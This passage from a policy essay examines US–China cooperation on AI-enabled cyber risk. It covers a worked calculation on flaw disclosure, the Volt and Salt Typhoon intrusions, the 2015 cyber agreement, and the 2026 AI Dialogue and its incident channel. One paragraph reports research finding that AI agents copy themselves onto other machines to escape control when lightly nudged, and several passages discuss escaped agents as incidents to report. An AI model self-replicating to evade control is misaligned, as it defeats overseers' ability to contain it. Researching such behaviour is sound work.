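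Bessent draws the opposite lesson from the American lead. He told CNBC in May that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all, as TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026) reported. If he is right, parity would remove China's motive for talking. Da Wei, who directs the Tsinghua centre behind the Brookings dialogue, gives a Chinese view in which confidence makes Beijing more restrained. Da wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that China now sees itself as an equal and worries less that American containment will hold back its development. TNW was less optimistic, concluding from the same claim that a China which thinks it is winning has little reason to make concessions for an agreement it never asked for.

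These theories cannot all be right, and none has much evidence for it. The simplest form of the parity view has some evidence against it, because the two governments agreed to the AI Dialogue and the incident channel in September, when Chinese models still trailed at turning flaws into working attacks.

A defender of the parity view could answer that a channel is not a serious deal. The Cold War supports that distinction. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, when the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads, but did not sign a treaty limiting strategic weapons until 1972, when the two arsenals were much closer. Parity seems to matter more for limits on weapons than for an arrangement to exchange warnings. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, and Carl Schonander, a former US diplomat, recommend the easier kind of arrangement. In *How the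 US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), they call for a modest exchange of technical practices with no negotiated outcome, excluding export controls and access to American models.

It is also unclear when parity would arrive. *Before parity* cites a forecast by Anthropic's founder that Chinese and open-source developers would match Mythos within six to twelve months, or between October 2026 and April 2027. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says practitioners at a Chinese AI conference in July described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese laboratories could match one American model on schedule and still be behind the next. Governments that waited for parity might wait through the years when attacks become easiest to carry out.

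### When a government should give up a flaw

Better defence also makes each government's own spying harder, because its spies use the flaws that its defenders want repaired. The following example uses invented numbers in arbitrary units.

Suppose a government's spies know of a flaw in widely used software, and keeping it secret is worth 3 units to them. Suppose also that any third party that rediscovers the flaw will use it, doing 20 units of damage to the country. Telling the software's maker gives up the 3 units but, in the simplest version, removes the danger. The expected damage from secrecy is 20 multiplied by the chance of rediscovery, so disclosure is the better choice once that chance exceeds 3/20, or 15%.

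| Chance of rediscovery | Expected damage from secrecy | Value to the spies | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 3 | Keep the flaw |
| 15% | 3 | 3 | No difference |
| 30% | 6 | 3 | Tell the maker |

A rise from 5% to 30% therefore reverses the decision, even though the flaw is as useful to the spies as before and would do the same damage if others used it.

Two studies published in 2017 estimated the real rate. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied more than 200 zero-day flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws, many of them in web browsers and phone software, and estimated that between 15% and 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. In the example, keeping the flaw is the better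 choice at RAND's rate, but giving it up is at least as good at the higher rate. The two teams studied different kinds of flaw, which probably explains much of the difference between their estimates.

Both estimates are out of date because they predate models that can search large programs for flaws. AI has probably raised the rate at which separate searchers find the same flaw, since two strangers who use the same model on the same code may well find the same mistake, and far more people can now search. The size of the increase is unknown, so the 30% in the example is an assumption. If software contains a vast number of flaws, even busy searchers may seldom find the same one.

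Relaxing the other assumptions changes the threshold. Many people who rediscover a flaw are honest researchers who would report it, so the chance of hostile use is lower than the chance of rediscovery. Patches also protect only the organisations that install them. If disclosure prevented half the damage instead of all of it, the threshold would double to 30%, and a government facing the higher rate in the table would gain only as much from disclosure as it lost.

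A spy agency's incentive to report a flaw also depends on who uses the software. Few American organisations depend on WeChat, so a flaw in it could do the United States little direct harm, and American spies who found one would have almost no selfish reason to report it. As China replaces foreign software with its own, Chinese spies will have just as little reason to report flaws in American products. Self-interest favours disclosure mainly for software that both countries use, such as the Linux and Apache programs in which Z.ai's models found flaws. The two countries will have less software in common as their technology separates.

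### What talks would add

That calculation doesn't involve the other government. A country can report a flaw to the maker by itself, and users in both countries can install the patch. Calif, a Californian company, found a weakness in WeChat, and China's Tencent dealt with it without a treaty. The United States could also do much more by itself. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations, recommends better shared visibility into Chinese hacking, penalties for it, tougher networks and more federal expertise. None of this requires Beijing's help, so advocates of talks have to name something that does.

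The most convincing candidate for a shared interest is telling an accident from an attack. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, warned just before the May summit that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Chan describes a related danger, in which a criminal or terrorist group attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from the other. Stronger defences would make both events rarer, but Chinese officials would still need another way to find out whether an intruder in a Chinese network was an American weapon or an American company's experiment. Asking Washington would often be the quickest way, if Beijing believed the answer.

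Talks could also give investigators information that only the other side has. When someone misuses a model, the developer has the account details and a record of the user's requests, but the victim may be on another continent. Chan suggests that the two countries share limited information of this kind, including patterns of behaviour and suspected groups. A looser American proposal before the September summit would have asked laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked attacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026).

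Common safety rules are a weaker reason. Chan worries about "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker refused by one country's models turns to the other's. Neither government can prevent that alone, and it isn't obvious that they could do so together now that capable open-weight models are in circulation. Zheng Lefeng shares the worry and concludes that cooperation between the two countries is necessary but far from sufficient, and would have to grow into a wider international arrangement.

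More basically, researchers need their governments' permission to work together. Will Knight, a senior writer at WIRED, visited Chinese laboratories and a conference in Beijing in the summer of 2026. He found that researchers there shared their American colleagues' worries that hackers will misuse models and that agents will get out of control. One computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai studies whether agents will copy themselves onto other machines to escape control. The scientist finds that they will with a little nudging, and wants to work on the problem with Americans.

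The scientist told Knight that restrictions on the American side prevent that. The scientist had also built a test of models' hacking ability and wanted American companies to take part, but they were not sure how they could. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT who spoke at the conference, told Knight that almost everyone in AI could agree that the field does not need a "Chernobyl moment". Even if scientists agree, only governments can lift the legal restrictions.

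Chinese scholars who favour cooperation mostly propose limited measures. Xiao calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Sun Chenghao, also at the Tsinghua centre (CISS), wants the governments to name the departments responsible and agree which incidents require a warning, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). A CISS essay calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Beijing think tank, makes the broader claim that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to lead the world towards effective rules.

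Their support is conditional. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University told Chinese readers in May that exchanges must be reciprocal, and that China would not accept risk assessments defined by the United States alone. Cai also wants to limit the talks to serious dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so that "AI security" does not become an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. Qi Haotian adds that safety measures must leave room for poorer countries to develop.

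American advocates are hardly more ambitious. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America thinks unmonitored agents could now do massive damage in either country. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, would count the talks a success if each side could see what the other fears and is doing about it. Chan stresses the case for cooperation but told reporters before the summit to expect no major agreements, because Washington had so many other grievances to air. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, was also doubtful but saw some room to exchange information about incidents.

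Critics in both countries suspect the other side of bad faith. Jamestown Foundation's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI’s Future* argued in 2024 that Beijing's interest in collaborating on AI was less genuine than it looked, and cited American hopes in the 1990s that the internet would loosen the Communist Party's grip. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Both suspicions are most persuasive when the talks involve handing over technology or accepting limits on it. A warning that an AI agent has escaped gives away much less, though it reveals that a company lost control of the agent.

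Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports most of Chan's proposals but doubts that they will be enough. O'Hanlon writes that efforts to stop dangerous groups are likely to work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose instead of deploying advanced technologies against one another.

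## The objection that each government is the other's main cyber threat

A country planning its cyber defences starts with the attacker with the most skill and the most reason to attack. For the United States and China, that attacker is the other country. American intelligence agencies have for years ranked China as the most active cyber threat to US networks. A sceptic can therefore argue that neither government can usefully plan its defence with the other, even if their diplomats are sincere.

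Almost any useful information a government shares about defence also helps an attacker. If American officials ask Beijing about a suspicious server in Shanghai, they reveal that they have noticed it, and the hackers behind it can move to another one. The officials who know most about attacks tend to work for the agencies that carry them out, such as China's Ministry of State Security and the US National Security Agency (NSA). Each government also benefits from weak spots in the other's networks, so it has a motive to withhold the information that would help the other most. Even a sincere agreement about criminals and runaway AI agents might leave each country exposed to the other's hackers, who could black out its cities in a war.

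### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that American agencies say works for the Chinese state. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access...*, an advisory from February 2024, says the group broke into communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the American mainland and in territories including Guam, and had kept its access to some networks for at least five years.

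The group usually got in through a flaw in a router or firewall, stole an administrator's password and copied the database that held the other users' passwords. It used tools built into Windows, so its activity looked like routine maintenance. Then it did almost nothing except return to copy the passwords again. In one network it probably took the database from three servers over four years.

The agencies judged "with high confidence" that the group was pre-positioning, mainly because spies would normally have taken documents. In one confirmed case, the hackers had reached a control system and could have moved on to a second. The advisory describes access that could disrupt water and energy controls, but no actual disruption. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) recounts that Microsoft had reached a similar conclusion in May 2023, but with medium confidence.

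Exposure has not stopped the group. In early 2024 the FBI dismantled a network of hacked routers that the group was using, and the group came to rely more on a method that researchers at the American telecoms company Lumen call Silent Train. The hackers route their traffic through a chain of hacked routers and other devices, use each chain for about four hours, and can build a new one in under two minutes. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, including defence contractors, water companies and emergency services, according to Kapko (2026), *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*. The victims also include Energy Department facilities, according to unnamed sources in DiMolfetta (2026), *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*.

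China denies all this. In 2024 its national computer virus centre published reports claiming that Volt Typhoon was a criminal extortion gang and that American agencies had invented the Chinese connection. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had come close to admitting the attacks at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December. Their remarks were indirect, but the American officials present took them as a warning about US support for Taiwan.

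Salt Typhoon is a spying operation. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which agencies from 12 other countries also signed, says the hackers had been breaking into telephone and internet companies and government, transport, hotel and military networks since at least 2021. The stolen data could let Chinese intelligence track its targets' communications and movements around the world. The advisory names three Chinese companies linked to the operation and says they supply China's military and the Ministry of State Security.

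In the United States, the hackers compromised hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon, and sought phone records and intelligence on senior officials, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). T-Mobile caught them early. Its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre near Seattle and cut the cable to the compromised system.

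The NSA and its partners had seen no zero-day exploits in the Salt Typhoon attacks. The hackers succeeded by using published flaws that the victims had not patched, so faster patching would have kept many of them out without help from Beijing.

A US House of Representatives investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecoms firms still had equipment and connections in the United States, and that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). Chinese experts replied that such claims misunderstand how global communications work (Chen, 2026, *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*). They have a point, and this accusation is weaker than some others, because internet traffic crosses many companies' networks and a company on the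 route does not necessarily know what it is carrying.

These operations show that the American half of the objection is well founded, and they continued during the diplomacy. In late August 2026, a few weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, US authorities seized internet domains that they linked to a years-long Chinese campaign against critical infrastructure and federal agencies (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*).

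### What China accuses the United States of

The National Time Service Center in Xi'an keeps Beijing time, the standard that Chinese telephone networks, banks and power grids use to synchronise their clocks. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre. The ministry said the NSA began in March 2022 by taking over employees' phones through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service. It said the agency later used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers, used 42 hacking tools there and tried to reach the high-precision timing system.

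If the account is accurate, the Americans were doing much the same thing to China that Volt Typhoon does to the United States. The public evidence is a technical analysis by China's own cyber emergency centre. The American embassy neither confirmed nor denied the accusation, and called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks.

There is better evidence that the NSA hacks Chinese targets in general. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed that the agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. Trump also said "You don't think we do that to them? We do" when a Fox News interviewer raised Chinese hacking in June 2025.

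Outsiders have documented Chinese operations much more thoroughly than American ones. This gap is weaker evidence of how much each country hacks than it may seem, because most of the large security companies that publish such research are American or work mainly for American and allied customers.

In July 2026, China's National Vulnerability Database, a platform linked to the industry ministry, warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The software could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) reported that the warning covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. The Chinese technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using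 the tool.

*China warns of backdoor in Anthropic Claude Code* (Pakistan Today, 2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer, Thariq Shihipar, had already said the company added the feature in March as an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation, and was removing it. Anthropic blocks access from China, but people there reach Claude Code through intermediaries. Both sides therefore agree that the software was tracking some users in China. "Backdoor" is a misleading word for the feature, because the term usually means a hidden way into a computer, and the database described data going out. The warning concerned a company's conduct and contained no evidence of a US government operation. Still, Chinese users had a fair complaint that a programming tool was sending out data about them without notifying them.

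### How each country handles software flaws

Both governments also collect software flaws, and each suspects the other of collecting them for use in attacks.

A Chinese regulation that took effect in September 2021 requires a company to report a flaw in its own product to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of it. The rule covers foreign companies that sell in China, and the reports go to the same database that issued the Claude Code warning. The regulation also restricts publishing flaws before a patch is ready and bans people from giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

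If the maker of the power company's remote-access program discovered the flaw with long user names, the Chinese government would know where it was within two days, probably weeks before the power company did.

The ministry has shown that it wants to learn of software flaws early. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs, and privately reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j. This followed the usual standards of coordinated disclosure, but the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

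China can defend the rule as a way to warn operators of its critical infrastructure quickly. Americans are suspicious mainly because of who else sees the reports. A 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that the ministry's platform shares them with other bodies, including part of the Ministry of State Security. In 2022, Microsoft said that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, probably partly because of the rule. Neither the study nor Microsoft traced a reported flaw to a particular attack, so the suspicion is reasonable but unproven.

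The American system, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, covers flaws that government agencies already know about. Officials from the intelligence agencies and from departments such as Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security decide whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it secret for use in spying or attacks. They consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable the flaw is as a tool, much as in the previous section's calculation.

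The White House published the rules in 2017 and said that disclosure is clearly right in the vast majority of cases. Outsiders cannot check whether the government discloses most flaws, because it has said that it disclosed 39 in the 2023 fiscal year but not how many it kept. The rules also exempt some flaws that an agency received under an agreement with a foreign partner or a company. The NSA runs the secretariat, although it has more to gain than most participants from keeping flaws secret.

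Chinese officials can point to WannaCry, which spread with the help of a software flaw that the NSA had kept secret. If Washington told Beijing about another flaw, they could suspect that the NSA had finished using it. American officials would have to assume that any flaw they reported to the Chinese industry ministry would reach Chinese hackers. The objection is strongest when it comes to sharing flaws, because neither government can inspect what the other does with them.

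### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The best test of the objection is an agreement that President Barack Obama and Xi announced in September 2015. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), a briefing for Congress, sets out its main terms. Neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking, and each would respond to the other's requests for help against malicious cyber activity. The White House text limited the ban to theft meant to give companies a competitive advantage, so it covered stealing a jet engine design to help an aircraft maker but not to help an air force.

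The agreement did not cover espionage for national security. Earlier that year, American officials had discovered that hackers they believed were Chinese had taken personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the Obama administration was careful to treat this as ordinary political spying. The director of national intelligence said he "kind of salutes them". The agreement did not prohibit pre-positioning either.

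The two governments also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline. The text reproduced in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red CyberPhone* shows that the hotline was for raising problems with requests for help, so it was more for complaints than for crises. China's Ministry of State Security and American intelligence agencies both took part in the dialogue. Each side thus included agencies that the other suspected of attacking it, and the talks still went ahead.

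Washington had applied pressure beforehand. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers, and in the weeks before Xi's visit officials signalled that they might use it against China. Rollins and colleagues cite media reports that China arrested a handful of hackers at American request before Xi arrived.

In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that breaches by China-based groups had fallen by 90% in two years, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). FireEye had reviewed 262 breaches by 72 groups, using records going back to 2013. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye's *Red Line Drawn* linked it to political and military reform in China, public exposure of Chinese hacking and unprecedented action by the US government.

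| Possible cause | When it happened | Could it have started the fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Public exposure of Chinese military hackers | From early 2013 | Yes |
| US indictment of five military hackers | May 2014 | Yes |
| Xi's reform of the armed forces | Announced in late 2013, main reorganisation from the end of 2015 | Possibly |
| US threat of sanctions | April to September 2015 | No |
| The agreement | September 2015 | No |

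The agreement and the threat of sanctions may still have kept the number of attacks down after it had fallen. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, who had led the Justice Department's work on economic espionage, stressed the role of the indictment. If he was right, embarrassment mattered more than punishment, because none of the five indicted officers had appeared in an American court. According to the Christian Science Monitor, FireEye suggested that the Chinese military might have taken central control of hacking and pushed out criminals. In that case, Xi was acting for domestic reasons and promised Obama something China was already doing.

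The fall may also have been smaller than it looked. FireEye could count only the breaches it detected, and a better-organised military would presumably be detected less often. According to CIO's *FireEye*, thirteen groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement, although the Chinese government may not have been behind all of them. Other Chinese groups were active in Russia and the Asia-Pacific region.

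The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was well outside the terms of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology service companies and their clients, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to lose by annoying Washington. The cybercrime dialogue had met three times by the end of 2016. The Trump administration held one round of a successor dialogue in October 2017, which also lapsed.

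Supporters of talks can fairly say that the two rivals reached a cyber agreement while spying on each other, and that it probably reduced commercial theft for about two years. But the sceptics have the stronger case over the longer term, because the agreement depended on American pressure and a calm relationship, and it left each country to check compliance through its own investigations.

### Replies to the objection

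Rivals have often agreed on narrow matters. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea, while their navies kept spying on each other. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced this in an interview in which he also complained of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

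These cases refute the claim that enemies have nothing to negotiate, but they are weaker evidence that a cyber agreement would hold. A captain can see another ship cutting across the bow, but a power company may take five years to notice an intruder. The promise on military AI is even harder to check.

A more specific reply is that a deal against third parties need not cover espionage. The two governments could help each other catch an extortion gang while continuing to spy on each other, and the 2015 agreement was based partly on that idea. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests that cooperation could cover AI-enabled fraud and transnational criminal groups. Such a deal largely answers the worry about helping an attacker, provided that the two sides share information such as suspects' account details, not details of unpatched software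 flaws.

Cooperation against a third party works less well when that party also sells to the state. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a private Chinese hacking company, along with two police officers. Prosecutors said the company hacked some targets on orders from Chinese security agencies, and hacked others on its own initiative and then tried to sell those agencies what it found. If the United States requested help against such a company, it would be asking Beijing to investigate its own supplier. Even cooperation on ordinary crime can suffer when relations worsen, as the end of the 2015 dialogue shows.

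The most persuasive reply is that the United States and China need a way to ask each other about cyber incidents because each is the other's main threat. American utilities expect Chinese hackers, so their staff would probably suspect China if they found an unexplained AI agent in a control system, and Chinese engineers would probably suspect the NSA. That suspicion makes it more likely that one government will retaliate for an accident, which is the danger Xiao has raised. Two friendly countries would run much less risk of this, so they would have less need for a way to ask each other.

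Asking the other government whether it ordered an attack helps only if the answer is believable, and a guilty government would usually deny it too. As an invented example, suppose American officials think there is a 60% chance that the Chinese state is behind an intrusion, and that an innocent government would always deny it while a guilty one would deny it 90% of the time. After a denial, the chance of guilt is (0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1), or about 57%, so the officials have learned almost nothing from the call.

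Suppose the Chinese officials also hand over a company's records showing how its agent escaped, and the records match what the American investigators found. If an innocent government could produce such records 70% of the time and a guilty one could fake them 10% of the time, the chance of guilt falls from 60% to (0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7), or about 18%. That might be enough to stop an official from recommending retaliation.

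The danger of misreading is therefore a good reason for hostile governments to talk, but it is a much stronger reason to exchange evidence than to exchange assurances. The evidence would usually come from a company, which would have to let its government show the records to a rival. Exchanging evidence would also do nothing about Volt Typhoon, whose access to American infrastructure is deliberate.

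## What is known about the official channel

For a company's records to clear up a dispute over an escaped AI agent, one government would need an official channel for passing them to the other. Washington and Beijing have agreed to build one but have said very little about it publicly: a few sentences each in September 2026, some brief answers to reporters and a speech by Bessent. Most of the other details in the press, including Washington's list of topics, came from unnamed sources.

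### Geneva in 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) traces the meeting to a commitment that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made at the November 2023 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The officials issued no joint statement and announced no decisions. The American side called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese side called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

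The two delegations had different priorities. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American team. The Foreign Ministry department that handles relations with North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, with support from the science and industry ministries, the planning commission and the internet regulator. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls, which restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. MacCarthy and Schonander conclude that each delegation should in future combine senior officials with technical experts.

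At the meeting, the Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to the chip controls. The next day, *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, cited experts who blamed American "hegemony" for undermining cooperation.

Carnegie sees no meaningful progress from the Geneva meeting, while AI Safety in China credits it with leading to the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally taken that position, but neither government has shown that the Geneva discussions led to it. No second round of talks followed. According to Geopolitechs, the second Trump administration at first showed little interest in AI safety talks and dealt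 with China mainly over chips and computing power.

### When the two governments agreed to talk again

The new agreement dates from May 2026, although some reports date it to July. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence" during Trump's visit to Beijing the week before, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

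The American record from May is much less clear. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods and two new boards to manage trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Yet AI Safety in China noted that Bessent counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

Trump's remarks may explain the omission. When Fox News asked whether he and Xi had agreed on any guardrails, Trump said they had talked about it but that it was "a little hard" to set limits while competing. Moments later he added that "we want to have some guardrails". If the White House was unsure what the president wanted from the talks, it had good reason to leave them out of a list of finished deals.

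According to Quartz (2026), Reuters on 21 July cited five unnamed people who said that the United States and China were planning talks for September and that Bessent would lead the American delegation. The place, participants and agenda were still undecided. One of the five said China would spend the next month consulting internally on which ministry's officials should take part. The Washington Examiner reported the same plans that day and said the two countries had agreed to the talks at the May summit.

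According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. No official text says who asked first. The commentators also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened in the talks.

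### New York, 20 September

He Lifeng met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, in New York on Sunday 20 September. China's first account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contained only one sentence about AI, despite its headline, and the rest was about trade.

Four days later China's Commerce Ministry described the occasion in grander terms, as the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism", a series of trade negotiations then in its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese version in CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* adds that He and Bessent held the dialogue as heads of their two sides. "First" means first within the trade talks, since the Geneva talks took place more than two years earlier.

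So the AI Dialogue had already met once when the two presidents agreed to establish it later that week, which is why both governments then referred to the "next" exchange.

Bessent had proposed the alert system in New York, but for a few days it was unclear whether China would accept it. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, the Foreign Ministry told reporters to ask the responsible department, and US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the hotline was still a concept. Huxiu concluded that Beijing had accepted the dialogue but not the hotline. But the text China published after the summit contains a plain agreement to set up the channel.

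### The two September texts

Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House on the morning of 24 September. According to *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik, Xi said that two AI powers would compete but could also cooperate, and should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other. He also wanted the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse of AI. In the same account, Trump agreed that they should keep talking and cooperate more.

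For most of the next day, the summit seemed to have produced nothing formal on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House released its fact sheet late that night, and Xinhua published China's list of eight results, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), on 26 September. AI was seventh on China's list.

Each government published its AI passage in English. The wording below comes from the two texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, except for the terminology row, which draws on Berkowitz and Xinhua's list.

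| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Scope | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |
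| Terminology | The leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence" | No matching line |

Apart from the name, the two passages are so alike that negotiators had almost certainly agreed on the English wording together. The remaining differences are small. The American "by November" could mean any date before the month began, and Sputnik translated it that way, while the Chinese text specifies November. Nothing in the public record suggests that a round took place before 1 November, as the earlier deadline would have required, and on 10 November Bessent was still describing what he expected to discuss.

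Huxiu reports that when reporters asked China's Foreign Ministry about the name "super intelligence", the ministry said it respected the American wording. This suggests that Beijing tolerates the term but has not adopted it.

Both texts describe the channel as still to be set up. Neither text defines an incident, and neither passage mentions cyberattacks, which fall within the agreed scope only because they are among the "risks" of AI. The agreed wording therefore does not directly support the argument that the two countries share an interest in cyber defence. Support for that argument comes from each government's own separate statements.

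Some coverage also reported that the two governments had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. No official statement supports this, and guardrails are not mentioned in the AI passages or China's eight points. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that around the time of the summit Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The claim may go back to May, when Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would be "discussing the A.I. guardrails".

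Xinhua's list ends with a separate note that the two armed forces would soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. The note does not mention AI, and nothing published connects the memorandum with the incident channel. However, a military officer facing an unexplained cyberattack might have reason to use both.

### Whether the November exchange took place

The first public sign in November was discouraging. He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer spoke by video on the evening of 6 November, Beijing time. According to Xinhua's *何立峰与美财长、贸易代表视频通话* (2026), the Chinese side expressed serious concern about recent American trade restrictions, and the two sides agreed to keep using the trade mechanism. The account contains nothing about AI, even though He and Bessent had opened the dialogue and the next round was due that month.

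On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest public account of what Washington wanted, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit group in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of them. He warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. The plan included no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out.

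Testing and human judgement do not appear in the September texts, so Bessent's speech is good evidence of the American agenda but weak evidence of a joint one. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same event. According to a summary by the broadcaster Phoenix TV, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture but did not take up Bessent's proposals. Phoenix TV also reported that Washington would make "super intelligence" a focus of its consultations in Shenzhen, where APEC leaders were to meet on 18 and 19 November. It added that Bessent hoped to build the alert channel with China, which implies that the channel did not yet exist.

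Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The AI result that became public was their position on human involvement in military decisions. This understanding between the two presidents is not evidence that officials held the scheduled exchange on risks and benefits.

Two days before the two presidents met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the exchange as upcoming. A photo caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, did the same on 24 November, five days after the meeting. The caption is weak evidence, since an editor could have copied it from the September announcement.

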